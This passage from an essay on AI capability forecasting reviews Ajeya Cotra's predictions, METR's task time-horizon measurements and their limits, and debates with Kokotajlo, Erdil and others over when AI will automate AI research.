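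None of the four seems likely in the weeks that remain. In September, METR (2026) thought it unlikely, though with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI R&D. METR saw far more internal information for *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how close the company is to full automation.

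### The time-horizon miss

METR measures how hard a task is by how long a human expert needs for it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers run each AI model on more than a hundred software tasks and fit a logistic curve to the results. In terms of the logarithm of human time, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a one-half chance of success. That is an average over tasks that vary widely in difficulty for AI. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

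The longest time horizon on record in January was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explained how she had got from there to her median prediction of 24 hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, and two full doublings would give about 19 hours. She wasn't sure whether growth had sped up recently, so she added a few hours. Her median implies a doubling about every five months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's expanded task suite, put the newer rate at about tenfold a year, which would have given 48 hours.

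Her forecast lasted seven weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra did not take the implied growth, more than a doubling in under three months, literally because the estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few long tasks and the model could do most of them, so there was little evidence about the task length at which its success rate drops to half. For many of the long tasks, METR had also estimated how long humans take instead of measuring it.

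The raw results impressed her more. Of the suite's 19 tasks that should take a person over eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably. Agents had also written a browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, projects that would take a person weeks or months. With ten months of the year left, she no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess was over 100 hours, about three more doublings from 12 hours.

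She doubted that METR could build new tasks fast enough to test this. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite, so the suite can't reliably test either of her numbers. In June METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper limit on what the model can do. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

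METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

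### How much a time horizon can tell you

Even with enough long tasks, METR's estimate of the growth rate would be more reliable than its estimate of the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. That makes a constant doubling rate harder to interpret, but the relation between difficulty and the logarithm of task length looks close to linear above half an hour, where Cotra's forecast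 lies.

A bigger worry is that METR's tasks resemble what AI companies train on. *How to game the METR plot* says a company could raise its score by collecting more cybersecurity and machine-learning problems. It adds that only 14 tasks were in the range that mattered when it appeared, so one or two extra successes would move the result a lot. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's measure with data on work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. So Cotra could be right about 100-hour horizons on tasks like METR's while AI remains far less capable at ordinary office work.

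Cotra instead questioned whether very long tasks exist at all. You can't usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the one before. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to split, although its parts still affect each other. A month-long project often benefits from a design document and separate assignments, and people nearly always divide up work that takes years. She compared such projects to a school test with a hundred questions, which is a hundred tasks of thirty seconds each. METR likewise counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

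If all long projects split this way, AIs able to do 80-hour tasks consistently could make progress on a project of any size. Manager AIs would divide the work and other AIs would do the pieces, with good records so that no one had to remember the whole project. Beyond 80 hours, a longer time horizon would mean very little.

The word "consistently" matters because a year of work is about 25 pieces of 80 hours each. If the AIs succeed at each piece half the time, their chance of getting all 25 right on the first try is about one in 33 million. They would have to be far more reliable than a 50% horizon implies, or good at noticing failures and trying again.

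Another reason Cotra thought the scheme probably would not fully work is that people on a project rely on a sense of the bigger picture that never gets into the task list. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that sense might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to document far more than human teams do, and she thought the scheme might work for a surprisingly large class of software. A METR colleague suggested measuring difficulty by how long a task takes a large team instead of one person, since a team can already divide up work that splits easily.

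### The ten tasks

Cotra also made two predictions for each of five kinds of task, one she thought was about 80% likely to come true by the end of the year and a harder one she thought was about 20% likely. She scored them in August on Planned Obsolescence.

| Task | Chance | August | Early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play a game like Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | 80% | Done | Done |
| Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | 20% | Not done | Open until 31 December |
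| Organise a child's birthday party | 80% | Unclear | Open until 31 December |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Far off | Open until 31 December |
| Make a coherent four-minute video | 80% | Close | Open until 31 December |
| Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | 20% | Not done, but possible this year | Open until 31 December |
| Make a passable two-hour visual novel | 80% | Probably done | Probably done |
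| Make a ten-hour text game, or a visual novel, to match her favourites | 20% | Not done | Open until 31 December |
| Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done | Done |
| Write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theory journal | 20% | Done in spirit | Done, unless the prose must be good |

Several of these needed a judgement call, and Cotra gave much of the scoring to two AI models, Fable and Sol. Fable rated it likely that some agent had organised a birthday party without anyone writing about it. Sol's assessment differed, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's. The wedding was easier to settle because she was sure she would have heard about the first one. Fable finished one of the Pokémon games in about 50 hours. Cotra compared computation as well as time, and since a child's brain does much more computation, she thought the model had learned the game more efficiently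 than a child.

AI has made the most progress since August on the mathematics paper. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper. In October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely anyone can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. An unreleased model produced both the results and the manuscripts, according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP on the same day in November. The problem dates from the 1970s and is an algebraic relative of P versus NP.

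Any top journal would want those results, though the writing may not meet their standards. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years and thought the proof read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". But Cotra was mostly thinking of the mathematics, and by that standard something she thought 20% likely has happened.

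In August, her impression was that progress was running 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, and a rough count supports this. Her probabilities implied about five successes out of ten by the end of December, and there had been about four with 60% of the time gone, which is a third faster than an even pace. She warned against reading too much into the faster pace, because she had chosen tasks that are easy to specify, and those tend to be easier for AI. She also did not think it should automatically raise her probabilities of the extreme outcomes.

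### Other forecasters' errors, and calibration

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, found in October that most forecasters had also underestimated AI progress. Over 18 months, superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed that figure by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve an open problem of Millennium Prize standing until about 2054, but it did so in September 2026.

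Todd's own forecasts had also been too low. He had predicted 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% by September, also well above Cotra's 80%. He blamed his early misses partly on not knowing whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, which led him to pick numbers halfway between the old rate and the new one. Cotra did much the same when she nudged just under 20 hours up to 24. Her 2025 benchmark forecasts, by contrast, erred on the high side in a year when most of Todd's forecasters were too low.

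The direction of these errors is clearer than whether her probabilities were well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, and Cotra made five predictions about tasks at that probability. If they were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a 74% chance of getting at least four right, and someone whose "80%" events happen only 60% of the time would still have a 34% chance. But the predictions aren't independent, because one unusually fast year for AI pushes many of them the same way. A yes-or-no score also ignores timing, so Cotra could finish the year with almost exactly the number of successes she expected even though several came months early.

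The extreme outcomes will be even less informative if none of them happens. Cotra gave full automation of AI R&D a 10% chance this year, and so a 90% chance of not happening. A forecaster who gave it a 1% chance would have put 99% on it not happening. If it doesn't happen, the evidence will favour that forecaster over Cotra by a factor of only 1.1.

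## How Kokotajlo, Epoch researchers and others differ from her

In November 2023 Cotra spent three hours in a written debate with Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI. Both knew her compute model well but had arrived at very different dates. *AI Timelines* compares the three participants' median estimates of when AI will be able to do 99% of the jobs that people now do entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 2027, four years away. Cotra's was late 2036, 13 years away, and Erdil's was 2063, 40 years away.

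This is a harder test than automating AI research, which Cotra used for her 2022 median of 2040. Her forecast had therefore moved at least three or four years earlier in just over a year.

Kokotajlo kept the structure of Cotra's compute model but changed the inputs. In 2020 he had considered about half a dozen ways to forecast AI, including surveys of researchers and extrapolations of world output, and he thought hers was the best. In his version, training takes a few orders of magnitude less computation, because he gave less weight to the comparison with the brain and doubted that models would need much practice on long tasks. He also added his own guess at how much early AI would speed up AI research, until Davidson built that effect into the model.

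If Kokotajlo is right about long tasks, training would take far less compute. Suppose a model trains on 100 trillion lessons, each about a second long. If the average lesson had to last a million seconds (about 12 days), the top of Cotra's medium-horizon range, training would take a million times as much compute. Kokotajlo thought developers could keep the short lessons and add 100 million long ones, or fewer. Those 100 million would total 100 trillion seconds of experience, so adding them would only double the compute.

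By the time of the debate, Cotra agreed with him on both points and counted him among the few people whose 2020 views had been more accurate than hers. But she still expected AI to need more scale and more schlep than he did. Language models were poor at learning new things from a few examples, and they broke down on unusual inputs. She compared them to grizzly bears, which are born good at catching salmon, because a model could have excellent instincts for code and still be clumsy at anything its training had not covered. She had also expected the sort of products that appeared in 2023 to arrive in 2021.

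Kokotajlo accepted that he had overestimated how quickly companies would act, but he thought correcting for this added a few years at most. He could easily picture the milestone arriving in 2025, so he doubled the wait and got 2027. He thought plans with many steps tend to run late, unlike measured trends, which the slower scenarios were already based on.

Much of the nine-year gap between Cotra's and Kokotajlo's medians came from a modest disagreement about how likely AI was to reach the milestone before growth in training spending slowed. Spending could still grow very fast for three or four years, until a single training run cost tens of billions of dollars. After that, developers would have to wait for the world to build more chip factories. Cotra gave a 25% chance of reaching the milestone within that window, and Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. Progress would be much slower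 after the window, so lowering the probability from 50% to 25% pushes the median back a long way.

### Erdil's longer timelines

Erdil gave only a 50% chance that, looking back in 30 years, he would think a model like Cotra's or Davidson's had captured most of what mattered. If he had fully accepted such a model, his dates would have been similar to hers. Without one, he saw no clear route to AI that can replace people, so he assumed the long wait he thought normal for a technology that nobody has a concrete plan to build. He gave a one-in-three chance that the milestone would take more than 75 years. He was also wary of any argument with a wild conclusion, even if each step looked good, because he might have missed something.

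In his median scenario, training runs would reach 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ FLOP within five to ten years and then run into shortages. AI would become a valuable industry, much like today's technology industry, but would not transform the economy, because the systems would still have strange gaps in their abilities, like GPT-4's reported inability to play noughts and crosses. He expected individual AI companies to earn perhaps $30 billion a year after ten years, and thought AI might win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad after five.

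The gold took less than two years, and the $30 billion took less than three, based on the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. In early 2025 Erdil shortened his median from 40 years to 30, largely because of revenue. But neither result settles his main argument, which was about the gaps. He had said he would move substantially towards Cotra's dates if an AI trained on some kinds of video game became decent at an entirely new kind after about an hour of play.

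Kokotajlo also sketched a fast scenario, and all three estimated their probability of AGI by 2027 if each stage came true.

| Stage of the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better model that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Late 2024: a popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a bigger model that plays some games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
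| Late 2025: researchers at AI companies about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does nearly all the research at one company | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Erdil's jump at the last stage explains much of his disagreement with Cotra. He could hardly imagine an AI doing almost all the work of an AI company without already being generally intelligent. He said his figure would be far lower if the AI could do only the research. Cotra expected such a specialist, because developers would train it directly for research, and she expected general ability to follow later.

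### From brains to measured coding ability

Kokotajlo later joined with other forecasters in the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in 2025. It is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research. His median for that event moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing it, though he still thought 2027 was the most likely year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

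Like Cotra's, the group's forecasting model estimates how much computation a milestone needs after allowing for better algorithms. It bases this estimate on the measured performance of AI systems, whereas she based hers on the brain. The main milestone is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. This is roughly parity, in Cotra's sense, for programming alone.

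The model originally extrapolated METR's time horizons until they reached the level an Automated Coder would need. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New AI models had kept up the fast recent trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the required horizon, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which is as much a judgement call as the weights in Cotra's 2020 model. At a steady four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

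Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. So in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method they preferred, based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months to go = doubling time in months × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

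Kokotajlo's best guesses were an uplift of 2 now and 20 at the milestone, with a doubling time of five months. That makes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028.

The current uplift is uncertain. A METR experiment found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who relied on AI tended not to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at 4 in April, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. If the true figure in August was 1.04, Kokotajlo's other guesses would give a date of spring 2030. Staff probably overrate their own speed, but Lifland and colleagues point out that this bias would have to grow quickly to explain the trend. The survey figures also imply that Anthropic's programmers passed an uplift of 2 around the start of 2026, only slightly later than in Kokotajlo's 2023 scenario.

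The three authors still disagreed after weighing all their methods. Assuming companies go as fast as they technically can, their August medians for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

### Matching the milestones

Kokotajlo's forecast of November 2027 is more than two years earlier than Cotra's early 2030, but his is for the automation of coding and hers is for parity in all of AI research. The AI Futures Project's nearest equivalent to her milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher". A company would rather have such AIs and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. This standard is somewhat stricter than parity, which compares the AIs with the researchers a company actually has.

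| Milestone | Forecaster | Date of forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do 99% of remote jobs | Kokotajlo | November 2023 | 2027 |
| | Cotra | November 2023 | Late 2036 |
| | Erdil | November 2023 | 2063 |
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | August 2026 | November 2027 |
| AI research parity | Cotra | April 2026 | Early 2030 |
| | Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | Early 2031 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo | August 2026 | About the end of 2028 |
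| | Kokotajlo | November 2026 | 2027 |
| AI production parity | Cotra | April 2026 | Mid-2032 |
| The same, plus winning wars | Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | Late 2034 |

Before November, Kokotajlo's forecast was a little over a year earlier than Cotra's, and it was for a slightly harder milestone. Greenblatt's was about a year later than hers on research and more than two years later on production, though his version of production parity also covers warfare. In early 2025 Cotra said she deferred heavily on timelines to Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, who used AI agents far more than she did, but a year later her dates were earlier than his.

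Writing for Redwood Research, Greenblatt had recently almost doubled his own estimate of the chance that AI R&D would be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15%, after seeing AIs complete software projects that would take a person months. An AI could easily check its results on these projects, so it could write tests and keep fixing its mistakes until the code passed.

Most AI research is different because experiments are expensive and someone has to decide which ones are worth running. When Greenblatt asked AIs to improve something people had already optimised well, the AIs made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress, because they were bad at finding good ideas and choosing between them. He thought this kind of judgement was improving considerably more slowly than general ability.

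### How much AI is speeding up Anthropic

METR's November report on Anthropic changed several of these forecasts within days. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. On their main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the historical rate on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the historical one.

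Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR suggested that the lower number may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

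METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues estimate from this that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Simple arithmetic gives the same figure. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, which brings the total to about 1.7. The 80% is the least well-supported of these numbers. Progress can also speed up because someone finds a better method, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes an earlier acceleration, visible on three of four measures, to models that reason before they answer. Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI this time.

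Cotra worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the company's progress. Capability depends on training computation and on algorithms. If computation grows at its old pace, algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress, so they must improve about two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and she assumed that the two matter equally:

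pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × computation for experiments)

If the computation for experiments stays the same, doubling the pace takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she settled on about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

These numbers bear on two arguments from the 2023 debate. In the first, Kokotajlo thought that an AI engineer working at ten times human speed would speed up algorithmic progress about tenfold, while Cotra expected a smaller gain at first. In her calculation, a tenfold gain in labour makes algorithms improve only two to three times as fast. In the second, another participant argued that doubling the pace of AI research was at least as big a step as raising annual AI revenue from $100 billion to $10 trillion.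 Kokotajlo disagreed, and if METR is right, the pace doubled when revenue was closer to $100 billion.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suspects that computation for experiments explains some of the faster pace. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, which is a separate quantity. Under Cotra's formula, tripling the pace requires the product of labour and experiment computation to rise ninefold, so if Anthropic had three times as much computation for experiments as the old trend would have provided, it would need only three times the labour.

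### Forecasts after METR's report

Five days after the report came out, Lifland and colleagues said they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance of top-human-expert-dominating AI by the end of that year. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. They therefore kept only the simulated futures in which that happened. In those, the median arrival of a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027.

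When a model gives such a low probability to what then happens, the model may be wrong, and the few futures it produced that match events may not be a good guide. The group looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. It also ran simpler extrapolations without the full model. Most pointed to the second half of 2027, and one reached mid-2028.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thought some people were overreacting to a report that mostly confirmed what AI companies had been saying. Tadepalli objects more to the next step, from automated AI research to AI that beats experts at everything else. People with long timelines often accept that AI will automate AI research but doubt that this step will follow quickly, since data from other fields may be slow to collect. METR studied only AI research,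 so its findings give them no reason to change their minds.

Cotra's April medians all predate the report. In November she calculated that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but she called this a naive extrapolation, so it is not a median forecast. She works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report. Greenblatt helped with the modelling for her essay, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on it, so the forecasters' reactions to the report are not independent.

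Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo again in late November. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives over 50%. Erdil does not think the evidence supports much confidence that better AI can keep making AI research more efficient, over many orders of magnitude, with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed real-world data.

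His median date for full automation is 2040. In 2023, his median for automating remote jobs alone was 2063. For 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at about human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence.
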